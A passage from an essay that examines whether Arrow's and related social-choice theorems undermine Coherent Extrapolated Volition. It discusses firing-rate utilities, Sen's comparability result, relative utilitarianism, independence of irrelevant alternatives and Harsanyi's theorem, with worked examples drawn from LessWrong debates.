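In the 2011 post, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, proposed a way around the conversion problem. He noted that the economist Vilfredo Pareto had found no natural unit for utility, since people's behaviour seemed to reveal only the order of their preferences. Muehlhauser claimed that neuroscience had now found one, so nobody would have to choose a scale. He said the brain encodes preferences cardinally, in action potentials per second, the number of electrical pulses a nerve cell fires each second. In his view, an AI could read these rates and build from them a utility function that meets all four conditions.

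Commenters doubted the evidence. Muehlhauser relied on his own earlier post about the neuroscience of decisions, but neither Scott Alexander, a frequent contributor to the site, nor another reader could find the relevant passage in it. The other reader guessed that the claim came from a few pages of the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher's textbook *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*. Kaj Sotala suspected that the claim was a dangerous oversimplification of a very complex system. He urged Muehlhauser to submit it to a peer-reviewed journal, and added that economists would cite it endlessly if they took it seriously.

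Alexander's main worry was that the firing rates track something like "wanting", while CEV should start from something closer to "approving". A smoker may badly want a cigarette but wish he didn't. Likewise, a signal that drives choices might register Fred's wish to kill Steve at full strength, even though extrapolation is supposed to remove that wish.

Other commenters accepted the measurement for the sake of argument and asked what would follow. Wei Dai did this in objecting morally to weighing people by their brains' own scales. roystgnr imagined someone who gains the ability to modify himself and multiplies all his utilities by 100. His own decisions stay the same, because his options keep their order and the gaps between them keep their proportions. But in a sum over many people, his preferences now count a hundred times as much. If he prefers A to B by one unit and 99 others each prefer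 B to A by one unit, B wins 99 to 1 before the change and loses 100 to 99 after it.

CEV makes this case less far-fetched, because extrapolation includes working out who people would be if they were more the people they wished they were. Someone who wishes he felt things more passionately might, after extrapolation, have a brain that registers stronger preferences. Eugine_Nier had a related worry about utility monsters, people whose utility numbers are so large that maximizing the sum of utilities would mostly benefit them.

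### Do firing rates stay put?

Firing rates also seem to depend on what else is available, the same problem the 0 to 10 scale had. Some of the evidence comes from recordings in monkeys that Glimcher himself, Kenway Louie and Lauren Grattan reported in 2011. The monkeys chose between targets by looking at them, and the targets carried different amounts of reward. In the lateral intraparietal cortex, a region involved in directing the eyes, cells fired faster when their own target was worth more and slower when the other targets were worth more. The pattern fitted a formula called divisive normalization, which roughly divides the value of each option by a constant plus the summed values of all the options.

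A simplified version shows how this would affect Muehlhauser's proposal. Suppose a cell's firing rate for an option is 100 times the option's value, divided by the sum of 10 and the total value of all the options on offer. Ann values A at 30, B at 20 and C at 0. Bob values A at 19, B at 31 and C at 40.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, offered A and B | 50.0 | 33.3 | |
| Bob, offered A and B | 31.7 | 51.7 | |
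| Sum | 81.7 | 85.0 | |
| Ann, offered all three | 50.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Bob, offered all three | 19.0 | 31.0 | 40.0 |
| Sum | 69.0 | 64.3 | 40.0 |

B wins when only A and B are on offer. When C is added, A beats B, even though C comes last and nobody has changed how much they value anything. Muehlhauser's fourth condition was that adding an option C should not change the group's preference between A and B, so rates like these would violate it.

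The findings differ between brain regions, though. In 2008, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that cells in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, which is important for valuing goods, usually responded to a good in the same way whatever the alternative was. This favours Muehlhauser. But Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that cells of this kind adapt to the range of values on offer, so a given difference in value changes their firing less when the range is wide.

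In 2013, Louie, Glimcher and Mel Khaw reported that a more valuable third option makes monkeys and people worse at choosing between the other two, as normalization would predict. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues did not find the effect in two preregistered experiments with people, one of them a direct replication, which they published in 2020. Louie, Glimcher and Ryan Webb responded that normalization does influence such choices, and the two groups still disagreed. The failed replication tested people's choices, so it does not cast doubt on the original recordings from monkeys. Even so, anyone who uses firing rates to measure the strength of a preference has to decide which cells to record and under what conditions, and different decisions would give different totals.

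### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Even if all these problems disappeared and the AI could learn each person's cardinal utilities exactly, Arrow's conclusion would still hold as long as nobody could compare one person's utilities with another's. Amartya Sen showed this in 1970, and *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) restates the result.

Sen let the rule take utility numbers as input but required it to ignore anything that depends only on the choice of scale. VNM utilities have an arbitrary zero point and unit, so if all of Ann's numbers are multiplied by ten, they still describe the same preferences, and the collective ranking should stay the same.

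Simple addition fails this test. If Ann gives A utility 2 and B utility 1, while Bob gives A 1 and B 3, then B wins by 4 to 3. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten, so that she gives A 20 and B 10, then A wins by 21 to 13.

Sen's theorem shows that every other rule either fails too or breaks one of Arrow's conditions. He uses a lenient version of IIA, which lets the collective ranking of A against B depend on everybody's numbers for A and B. He proves that this version becomes the strict one without comparability.

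Take any two profiles in which everybody ranks A against B the same way. Ann might have A at 2 and B at 1 in the first, and A at 50 and B at 10 in the second. Multiply all her numbers in the first profile by 40 and subtract 30, and she has A at 50 and B at 10 there too. Such a conversion exists for any two pairs of numbers in the same order. To get from the pair u(A), u(B) to the pair v(A), v(B), multiply by

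(v(A) − v(B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

and then add whatever constant makes the numbers for B match. The multiplier is positive because both differences have the same sign. For a person who is indifferent between A and B, adding a constant is enough.

We can convert Bob's numbers in the same way, with his own multiplier and constant, and then everyone else's. Because people's scales aren't comparable, the converted profile carries the same information as the first, so it must produce the same collective ranking. It also matches the second profile exactly on A and B, so by the lenient version of IIA those two must agree on A against B. The first and second profiles therefore give the same collective ranking of A against B, even though they share only the order in which each person put the two options. This is Arrow's own IIA, and from there his proof runs as before and ends with a dictator.

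The thermometer from the discussion of cardinal scales helps explain what went wrong. If its zero point and unit are unknown, two readings show only which day was hotter. I need a third reading to compare differences, for instance to say that the gap between Monday and Tuesday was twice the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday. Similarly, Ann's utilities can show that she prefers A to B ten times as strongly as she prefers B to C, but that comparison involves C, and IIA does not let the rule use C when it ranks A against B.

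Rules that do use a third option can make use of cardinal utility. The classic case is John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which multiplies people's gains over a fixed starting point, such as the status quo. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that Nash justified it by the same requirement, that rescaling any one person's utilities should not change the result.

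If the status quo is worth 0 to both Ann and Bob, and they value A and B as before, A scores 2 × 1 = 2 and B scores 1 × 3 = 3. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten changes the scores to 20 and 30, so B still wins. But if the status quo is terrible for Bob, at −9, his gains are 10 from A and 12 from B. With Ann's original numbers, A scores 2 × 10 = 20 and B scores 1 × 12 = 12, so A wins. Ann's and Bob's numbers for A and B have not changed, so even the lenient version of IIA fails. Kalai and Schmeidler's 1977 theorem, on which the anonymous 2013 post relied, also concerns utilities without a common scale.

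### What each kind of information allows

Sen's method lets us ask what an AI would have to know about people for an acceptable rule to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the main cases, which differ in how much someone could change the numbers representing people's preferences without changing the information they carry.

| What the AI knows | Changes that make no difference | A statement this supports | Rules that meet Arrow's conditions |
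| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal preferences | Any relabelling that keeps each person's order | Ann prefers A to B | None |
| Cardinal utility without comparison | A separate unit and zero point for each person | Ann's gap between A and B is twice her gap between B and C | None |
| Comparable levels | One order-keeping relabelling for everybody | Ann is worse off under A than Bob is under B | Favour the option whose worst-off person is better off |
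| Comparable units | One unit for everybody, separate zero points | Ann gains twice as much from A as Bob loses | Add up the utilities |
| Comparable zero points | Any relabelling that keeps each person's order and zero | Ann is below zero under A and Bob is not | Prefer the option with fewer people below zero |

In the first two rows, some rules satisfy every condition except non-dictatorship. The rule in the last row needs a tie-break, and the encyclopedia's version follows one fixed person's preferences whenever two options have the same number of people below zero.

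The worst-off rule is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls applied it to what he called primary goods, such as income and wealth, rather than to welfare. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person under each option, then the third, and so on. If Ann has 2 under A and 1 under B, and Bob has 1 under A and 3 under B, the worst-off person has 1 under either option. The second-worst-off has 2 under A and 3 under B, so leximin chooses B.

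The two kinds of comparison can support opposite verdicts. Suppose A gives Ann 5 and Bob 4, while B gives Ann 2 and Bob 9. The worst-off rule picks A, because its lowest score is 4 and B's is 2. The sum picks B, by 11 to 9. If only levels are comparable, Bob's 9 could just as well be 6, since the order of the four numbers stays the same. The sum would then pick A, by 9 to 8, while the worst-off rule would still pick A.

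If only units are comparable, lowering both of Bob's numbers by 3, to 1 and 6, gives an equally good set. The sum still picks B, by 8 to 6, but the worst-off rule switches from A to B, because the lowest number is now 2 under B and 1 under A. An AI would therefore need comparable units to use the sum and comparable levels to use the worst-off rule. Weighted sums raise further questions, which Harsanyi tried to answer.

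Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even if both levels and differences of welfare can be compared between people, the possible rules must still ignore a range of issues about how welfare is distributed.

### Where a common scale could come from

Sen's theorem shows that Muehlhauser was wrong to say that replacing ordinal preferences with cardinal ones gets past Arrow. But his proposed unit, action potentials per second, would be the same for everybody. If it measured preferences correctly across people, it would put the AI in the fourth row of the table, and adding up firing rates would meet all of Arrow's conditions. That result depends on preferences being comparable between people, which Muehlhauser never argued for.

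A shared physical unit is not enough to combine people's preferences. If we measured how much people want something by how loudly they shout for it, we could record everyone in decibels, but the loudest person may just have the strongest lungs. To get from firing rates to a collective choice, we must also assume either that equal rates mean equally strong preferences in different people, or that people with equal rates deserve equal weight. Neuroscientists might find some evidence for the first assumption, for example that rates and reported feelings are related in the same way in most people. I don't see how any recording could establish the second, which Wei Dai and roystgnr both attacked and nobody in the thread defended.

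The 2009 procedure imposes a common scale by giving everybody the same range from 0 to 10, so nobody can multiply their scores by ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with a similar method, in which voters give options grades such as A, B and C. Some people are tougher graders than others, so a B from one voter may be higher praise than an A from another. The philosopher Michael Morreau has shown that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely enough, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

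Setting the ends of the scale at each person's best and worst outcomes makes the numbers definite, but it is doubtful that this makes them fair. The encyclopedia's example is someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar. Both get the top score for their best outcome, but it is not obvious that they are then equally well off. One could still defend giving everyone the same range as a principle of fairness, like one person, one vote, and this seems reasonable to me for an election. But that defence does not claim that the scale measures how strongly people prefer things.

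Somebody therefore has to choose the scale, and the choice involves a value judgment. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe a preparatory stage in which an ethical observer picks comparable numbers for everybody. They say that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about which numbers to pick, and that the theory cannot resolve their disagreement. They also discuss the economist Abram Bergson's distinction between a private citizen judging what is good for society and a public official whose only aim is to carry out other citizens' values under some collective rule. Arrow agreed that his analysis was about the official. An AI that implements CEV is much closer to the official, because Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to put their own values into it.

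Letting extrapolated humanity choose the scale, as Yudkowsky could propose, would be another collective choice among more than two options, because there are many possible scales. Before the AI could add up people's wishes about the scale, it would need a scale for those wishes. So although Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, this answers the objection to CEV only if something else makes the strengths of different people's preferences comparable, and brain data alone do not.

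Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models a middle case between exact comparison and none, in which some pairs of mental and physical states are comparable between people and others are not. He finds that even very weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the choice to a relatively small set of options. Most people would agree that someone in agony is worse off than someone with a mild itch, even if they could not say by how much. Evidence from the brain could plausibly support rough judgments like that one, and an AI might then rule out many futures without knowing exactly how one person's well-being compares with another's.

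## Can independence of irrelevant alternatives be given up?

After Sen's 1970 result, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the obvious condition to reconsider, because it prevents a rule from using the information in cardinal utilities. The anonymous March 2013 post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* mentioned weakening IIA as a possible remedy. The post reaches this suggestion through a theorem that Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler published in 1977.

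### What Kalai and Schmeidler proved

Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's theorem would still hold if individuals and society both expressed their preferences as VNM utilities. Kalai and Schmeidler proved him right in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977), provided that the aggregation rule is also continuous. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) explains this result fairly clearly by comparing it with several related theorems.

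There are at least four options. Each person has VNM preferences over all lotteries on those options, and utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit count as the same preference. The rule takes one such preference from each person and returns a collective preference, which must also be of the VNM kind. The rule must satisfy the Pareto condition and two others:

- Cardinal IIA: take any subset of the options. If everyone's preferences among lotteries over that subset are the same in two profiles, the collective preferences among those lotteries are the same too.
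- Continuity: a small change in people's preferences must not make the collective preference jump.

Every rule that meets them copies one fixed person's preferences in every profile, including their strengths.

Kalai and Schmeidler state that the result is false without continuity. But according to Brandl and Brandt, Hylland (1980) pointed out in a comment, also titled *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, that the proof does not require continuity. They count his comment as an improvement on the theorem.

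Who is right about this matters little for CEV. Someone's VNM preferences over lotteries between just A and B depend only on how the person ranks the two, since anyone who prefers A will take whichever lottery gives A the better chance. On two options, then, cardinal IIA is the same as Arrow's IIA. Arrow's proof applies to the options themselves and shows that the collective always follows one person's strict preferences. The proof doesn't use continuity, which can only affect whether the collective also matches the strength of that person's preferences.

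### What the 2013 post got wrong

The post's author took continuity to be an assumption about human beings. On this reading, the theorem applies to an AI that models people with VNM utilities, because VNM theory has an axiom called continuity. It might not apply to an AI that models people differently.

VNM theory has a continuity axiom, which says that if someone prefers P to Q and Q to R, there is some lottery between P and R that they like exactly as much as Q. But Kalai and Schmeidler already assume that everybody has VNM preferences and call continuity an *additional* axiom, so theirs must be a condition on the aggregation rule. Dropping the VNM axiom would not help either, since Arrow's proof never assumes it. Despite this mistake, the author's broader conclusion that cardinal preferences alone do not let CEV avoid Arrow's theorem still holds, because Sen's theorem supports it.

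The commenter Nisan read the theorem correctly. He explained that if the AI may know people's utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, it must decide beforehand how to turn each person's preferences into one particular utility function. The theorem implies that any method of doing this either is discontinuous or gives a different answer when the AI leaves some options out. Nisan suggested that Yudkowsky probably did not care about one of these defects, or did not mind some randomness.

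Tolerating jumps does not help, for the reason just given, but a jump can be harmless. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo 2017) gives an example in which two people rate three options and the AI adds the ratings. Ann gives them 1, 0.5 + e and 0, where e is a tiny positive number, and Bob gives them 0, 0.5 − 0.5e and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5e and 1. However small e is, the middle option wins, and because VNM utilities have no absolute size, the totals represent the same collective preference as 1, 2 and 1 would. When e reaches zero, the preference jumps to complete indifference, which matters little because the options were almost tied anyway.

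Qiaochu_Yuan and Nisan also doubted that Kalai and Schmeidler had chosen the right definition of a small change. As Yuan read it, their definition puts complete indifference far from every other preference. He would have chosen a definition that puts indifference close to every preference, because shrinking all of a person's numbers towards zero does not change the preference they represent. The jump in the example of Ann and Bob would then not count as a jump.

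Choosing by chance leads back to the lottery over people, which gives one of them control of the whole future. Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the only one of Nisan's ways out that remains.

### An example with three people

Take the scale from 0 to 10 again, shrunk so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Yuan worked out that adding such scores fails cardinal IIA, because leaving out some options changes the scale. Three people are enough to show it:

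| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

B wins, and C comes last by a wide margin. Now suppose that C turns out to be impossible and the AI rescales everyone's scores without it. B is now the worst option for persons 1 and 2, so it gets 0 from each of them. A wins by 2 to 1.

Another commenter, ThrustVectoring, suggested building the rescaling into the rule. The AI would add the scores, remove the option with the lowest total, rescale and repeat. In the example, it would remove C and then choose A. jacobt replied that this is a cross between range voting and instant-runoff voting, and suspected it would share a known flaw of instant-runoff voting, in which an option can lose because it gained support. He preferred to fix everybody's scale permanently. With his method, B wins whether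 or not C remains possible.

### Three conditions under one name

People on the forums used "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for at least three different ideas.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow's IIA | People's opinions of other options, while the list of options stays fixed | The collective ranking of A against B |
| Stability | The list of options, which gains or loses C | The collective ranking of A against B |
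| Fixed scores | The list of options, which gains or loses C | Each person's own scores for A and B |

The 2009 post stated a stability condition: if a group prefers A to B, it should still prefer A to B after somebody introduces C. Its author assumed fixed scores to show that adding scores from 0 to 10 meets this condition. Muehlhauser's 2011 post stated the same condition. Both posts drew conclusions about Arrow's theorem without stating Arrow's independence condition.

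Arrow's wording may have encouraged the confusion, because he stated the condition in terms of the options available in "a given environment". Michael Morreau notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that this phrase could mean one particular set of available options or any set. The impossibility proof needs the condition to hold for every set, including every pair, so Arrow must have meant any set. Read this way, the condition requires consistency from one profile to the next.

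A rule can satisfy Arrow's IIA without being stable. Suppose Ann decides whenever there are three options and Bob decides whenever there are two. On any one list the collective ranking is one person's ranking, so IIA holds, but removing C can reverse the ranking of A and B. jacobt's proposal is stable but violates IIA. It is stable because the AI sets the scales once, on the complete list, and ignores which options later drop out. But if persons 1 and 2 come to think C is exactly as bad as B, their scores become 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. A then beats B by 2 to 1, even though the list is the same and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

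Arrow's framework has a fixed set of candidates, so Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. If a rule satisfies IIA, moving C to the bottom of everyone's list cannot change the order of A and B, so in this sense the rule is also stable when C does not run. This convention works well for rankings, but when the AI uses normalized utilities, an option at the bottom is not the same as an absent one. C is already at the bottom for persons 1 and 2, and B scores 0.6 with them only because C is so far below it.

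"Fixed scores" is not a condition on the rule at all, since it describes how voters behave.

### Paying to prevent a future

In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky asked what goes wrong if the AI simply adds utilities. After Nisan answered, Yudkowsky wrote that when a rule that seems morally sensible violates an axiom of one of these theorems, that axiom is often not very appealing, and is frequently independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

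One of his examples was a trade with a machine that wants only paperclips. If a formula gave the machine a star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being he gained, he would want to call off the deal, even if it left him better off. He suggested dividing the gains by how much matter the trade affects. AlexMennen did not see how this conflicted with adding utilities, since a sum can give the paperclip machine a tiny weight. That seems right, and the example is more about how to choose the weights than about IIA.

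Yudkowsky's other example, which does concern IIA, is an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on influencing what happens, so that nobody can become a utility monster. He saw no obvious reason why people should be able to pay only to bring a future about and not to prevent one. If they can pay to prevent futures, removing a future that was never going to win can change what somebody has to pay, and he thought that morally it should.

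He gave no numbers, but a small example shows the mechanism. Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan each have ten coins to put on or against possible futures. Each coin against a future cancels one on it, and the future with the most coins left wins. Ann wants A and dreads C. Bob wants B and puts seven coins on it. Cat and Dan want C, put six coins each on it, and don't care about A or B. If Ann puts all ten coins on A, C wins by 12 to 10. If she moves some of them against C, A and C fall by the same amount, so C stays two ahead of A. Her best option is to put six coins against C, which leaves C with 6, so B wins with 7.

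If C had not been an option, Cat and Dan would have kept their coins and A would have beaten B by 10 to 7. The presence of C therefore changed the winner from A to B, although C did not win. The auction violates Arrow's IIA as well as stability, because A also wins if C stays on the list but Cat and Dan come to dislike it.

This does not look unfair. Two people wanted C, Ann used most of her influence to stop them, and she could not spend the same coins again on A. But that judgment depends on what C is. If C is a future in which Cat and Dan own Ann as a slave, charging her to prevent it looks like extortion, and most people would say she should not have to pay at all. The auction supports dropping IIA where everyone's wishes have an equal claim to consideration, but it doesn't show that they always do.

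### What third options reveal

Three years earlier, MacIver (2010) made a different case for dropping IIA in his blog post *Irrelevant alternatives aren't*. He argued that a voting system satisfying Arrow's conditions would be a bad idea even if one existed. In his example, one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks C, A, B, and two rank B, C, A. The voters split evenly between A and B, but three of the four prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A. MacIver concluded that the only fair ranking is B, C, A, because any other would make many more people unhappy.

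Counting overruled preferences supports the view that C should break the tie between A and B. The ranking B, C, A overrules four individual preferences between pairs of options, and every other ranking overrules at least six. This argument uses only rankings and the requirement that the result also be a ranking. A defender of IIA could answer that counting overruled preferences already assumes that C matters, but would then have to explain why the tie should stand.

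Maskin, an economist at Harvard, argues that third options also provide evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. His example uses the Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third.

| First group (45%) | Second group (55%) | Points for A | Points for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, C, B | B, A, C | 245 | 210 |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 245 | 255 |

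Nobody changes their ranking of A against B between the two rows, but the winner changes from A to B, which violates IIA. Maskin thinks this is reasonable because the first group's members probably see a larger difference between A and B when they place C between them than when they place C below both.

He proves this for an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the options. For any three different levels of utility, the gap between A and B is larger if someone ranks the options A, C, B than if they rank them A, B, C. With levels of 10, 6 and 1, for example, the gaps are 10 − 1 = 9 and 10 − 6 = 4. This observer considers the same three levels equally likely under either ranking, so on average the gap is larger when C lies in between. The inference can be wrong in a single case, because someone may rank A, C, B and barely care about any of them.

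Maskin replaces IIA with a weaker condition. The collective ranking of A against B must stay the same only if each person ranks A and B as before and also places the same number of options between them. The Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets both this condition and a few other mild ones, such as treating all voters and all options alike.

The weaker condition still prevents spoilers, which is the usual reason for wanting IIA. Maskin illustrates this with the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, though 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio voters had put Rubio last instead, Kasich would have won. No voter places Rubio between Trump and Kasich in either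 case, so Maskin's condition requires the same result in both and rules out this voting method.

Maskin works with rankings because, apart from lotteries, there is no known experiment for measuring how strongly a voter prefers something. The AI in CEV would supposedly know more than any such experiment could show, so it would not need to infer the strength of people's preferences from their rankings. His argument is a good reason to reject IIA, but a weaker reason to use the Borda count in CEV.

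Many economists share the 2013 author's view of the condition, as he gathered from a quick look at the literature. Maskin cites a dozen works since 1973 that consider variants of the condition. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea to impose IIA on every ethical method of combining preferences, and blames the influence of logical positivism on mid-century economics.

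### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the procedure in the three-person example relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over lotteries. By their account, the main change is that their version of IIA no longer requires collective preferences to ignore how strong people's preferences are. The quotation that opens their abstract gives the reason. If people's choices are our only evidence of whether Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Bob prefers B to A, we have to look at how each of them compares A and B with other options.

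Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, states a version of IIA that the procedure satisfies. If everyone agrees that C is exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options, such as a coin toss between A and B, then C is redundant and must not affect the collective ranking of the others. A redundant option lies within everyone's existing scale, so it cannot become anyone's best or worst. In the example with three people, C is not redundant, because persons 1 and 2 think it worse than both A and B.

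Dhillon remarks that her conditions assume no comparisons between people, yet the resulting rule fully compares everyone's utilities. She traces this mainly to anonymity, the condition that swapping people's preferences must not change the result. Anonymity rules out using a different scale for each person, so the rule still needs a value judgment to set a common scale. In relative utilitarianism, that judgment is that moving anyone from their worst option to their best counts for the same amount.

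That judgment has some appeal for CEV. In the 2013 thread, gwern warned that adding unscaled utilities would reward people for becoming utility monsters, much as a badly run election rewards ballot stuffing. Yuan imagined someone brainwashing a group into holding values of the brainwasher's choosing, then turning its members into utility monsters. Under relative utilitarianism, multiplying all your utilities by a hundred has no effect, and each brainwashed person counts for no more than anyone else.

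The mathematical support for the rule is good but not flawless. Börgers and Choo found errors in the version of Dhillon's theorem published in 1998 and do not know whether the theorem can be repaired. Their own, simpler derivation uses similar conditions, but it covers only a large part of all possible profiles and requires more than six times as many options as people. For eight billion people that means more than 48 billion futures, which is no obstacle. They also say that they are describing how a planner might make decisions, not how one should. Karni and Weymark (2024) count six earlier derivations and add their own, with a condition for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. So many derivations make it unlikely that the rule is an artifact of one set of axioms, but none of them proves that it is fair.

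### What keeping the condition would cost

Designers who insist on IIA have to give up something else. Brandl and Brandt drop the requirement that collective preferences be transitive, and they let the collective choose mixtures of options, such as lotteries or shares of a budget. Even then, only one rule treats everyone equally and satisfies both IIA and the Pareto condition. To compare two mixtures, it draws one option at random from each and picks a person at random. It ranks higher the mixture whose option that person is more likely to favour.

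On single options, this rule is majority voting and can produce cycles, but there is always at least one mixture that no other mixture beats. For Condorcet's three voters, it gives each option a one-third share. The 2013 author was unwilling to drop transitivity because of the worry that someone with circular preferences would keep paying to go round in circles. Brandl and Brandt also answer this worry: an agent that can choose from all mixtures at once picks its favourite and has no reason to trade it away.

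The difficulty for CEV is that the rule must assume people judge mixtures by how often one beats another in a random draw, whatever the size of the difference. Someone who ranks a pleasant future over a dull one and the dull one over a catastrophe would be indifferent between the dull future and a coin toss between the other two. Very few people would accept that coin toss. Brandl and Brandt show that if people instead have ordinary VNM preferences, such a rule exists only when each person sorts all the options into two classes, good and bad, and is indifferent within each class. The rule is then approval voting. Keeping IIA therefore means ignoring how much worse a catastrophe is than a disappointment. That seems to me a stronger argument against IIA than any of the voting examples.

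### Who writes the list?

Without IIA, the choice between A and B can depend on which other options are on the list. In the example with three people, a programmer who prefers B could make B win by adding C, which hardly anyone wants. A programmer who can decide the outcome by choosing which futures the AI considers has far more influence than anyone else, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

Rules differ in how easily someone can exploit them. The Borda count is especially vulnerable because it depends on how many options lie between A and B. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer A to B, so A wins. Now add a copy of B with slightly uglier street lamps, which everybody ranks just below B. If an option gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, A gets 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220 points and B gets 60 × 2 + 40 × 3 = 240, so B wins. Any future has countless trivial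 variants, and the result would depend on how finely the AI distinguishes them. Such a copy has little effect under relative utilitarianism, because a new option changes a person's scale only if it is better or worse for them than everything else on the list, and then only by the size of the difference.

This suggests that the best defence is to list every possible future at the start, as jacobt's fixed scales would require. Nobody could then gain by adding an option later. But each person's scale would run from their worst possible future to their best, so ordinary disagreements would take up a tiny part of it, and a smaller part for some people than for others. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by a thousandth of the distance between their worst and best futures, while one person prefers B to A by a hundredth. The nine preferences add up to 0.009, less than the one person's 0.01, so B wins.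 Yet the nine may care as much about A and B as the one does, and only dread some extreme future more.

Yudkowsky's auction handles such people better. Ann's dread of C costs her coins only because Cat and Dan want C. On a scale from 0 to 1, her dread reduces her say in the choice between A and B even if nobody wants C and C will never happen. This distinction, which nobody in the thread drew, suggests that some ways of breaking IIA are easier to defend than others.

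The complete list may also leave some people without a scale. If futures could keep getting better for someone without limit, that person has no best future to score 1. Dhillon's theorem avoids this by assuming a finite list, but for CEV somebody would have to decide where to limit the list.

Giving up IIA is a valid reply to the objection, since Arrow's theorem does not rule out procedures that violate the condition, and there are good reasons for violating it. But the programmers would have to specify which futures set each person's scale before the AI combined anybody's wishes.

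## Does Harsanyi's theorem show how to combine people's values?

Relative utilitarianism belongs to a family of rules that multiply each person's utility by a weight and add the results. In 1955, Harsanyi gave a reason to use a rule from this family. He proved that if a collective preference satisfies the VNM axioms and ranks two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, it must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Qiaochu_Yuan, commenting on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, thought this theorem was more relevant than Arrow's.

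Alex Mennen explained the theorem on LessWrong around the start of 2013, in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. He used it to argue for adding up utilities. He wrote that readers who disliked this because of utility monsters had "better learn to like it", because any other method can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone.

### Mennen's three axioms

1. Every person, and the AI, is VNM-rational, meaning that each acts to maximize the expected value of some utility function.
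2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
3. There is at least one pair of choices A and B such that every person prefers A to B.

A "choice" here can be a lottery, which matters a great deal. It follows that the AI maximizes the expected value of c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ, where each u is one person's utility function and each c is that person's fixed weight. The third axiom fails only in odd cases, such as a world of two people who want exactly opposite things.

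Harsanyi used a single condition in place of the second and third axioms, that if everybody is indifferent between A and B, the AI is too. Mennen derives this condition from his own axioms. Suppose everybody is indifferent between A and B, and everybody prefers some C to some D. One lottery gives C with a small probability and otherwise A. Another gives D with the same probability and otherwise B. Everybody prefers the first lottery, so the AI must too, however small the probability. But if the AI preferred B to A, a small enough chance of C or D could not outweigh that preference, and the AI would choose the second lottery. So the AI does not prefer B to A, and the same argument with A and B swapped shows that it does not prefer A to B.

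This also answers the objection that an AI could harmlessly have preferences about things nobody cares about. If a VNM-rational AI wanted a distant galaxy to contain an even number of stars, it would accept some small risk to everybody on Earth to make that happen.

### Why the result is a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs only two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry is worth 0.7 to Bob. The AI has a scale of its own, on which two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. To find what it must think of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two coin tosses:

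| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First toss | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | Ann coconut, Bob coconut |
| Second toss | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent too, and therefore so is the AI. Its utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for the two results, and two coconuts are worth 0, so

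U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

An apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, U(apple, coconut) is therefore 0.6w, where w is U(banana, coconut). In the same way, U(coconut, strawberry) is 0.7v, where v is U(coconut, banana). The AI's utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is the weighted sum 0.6w + 0.7v.

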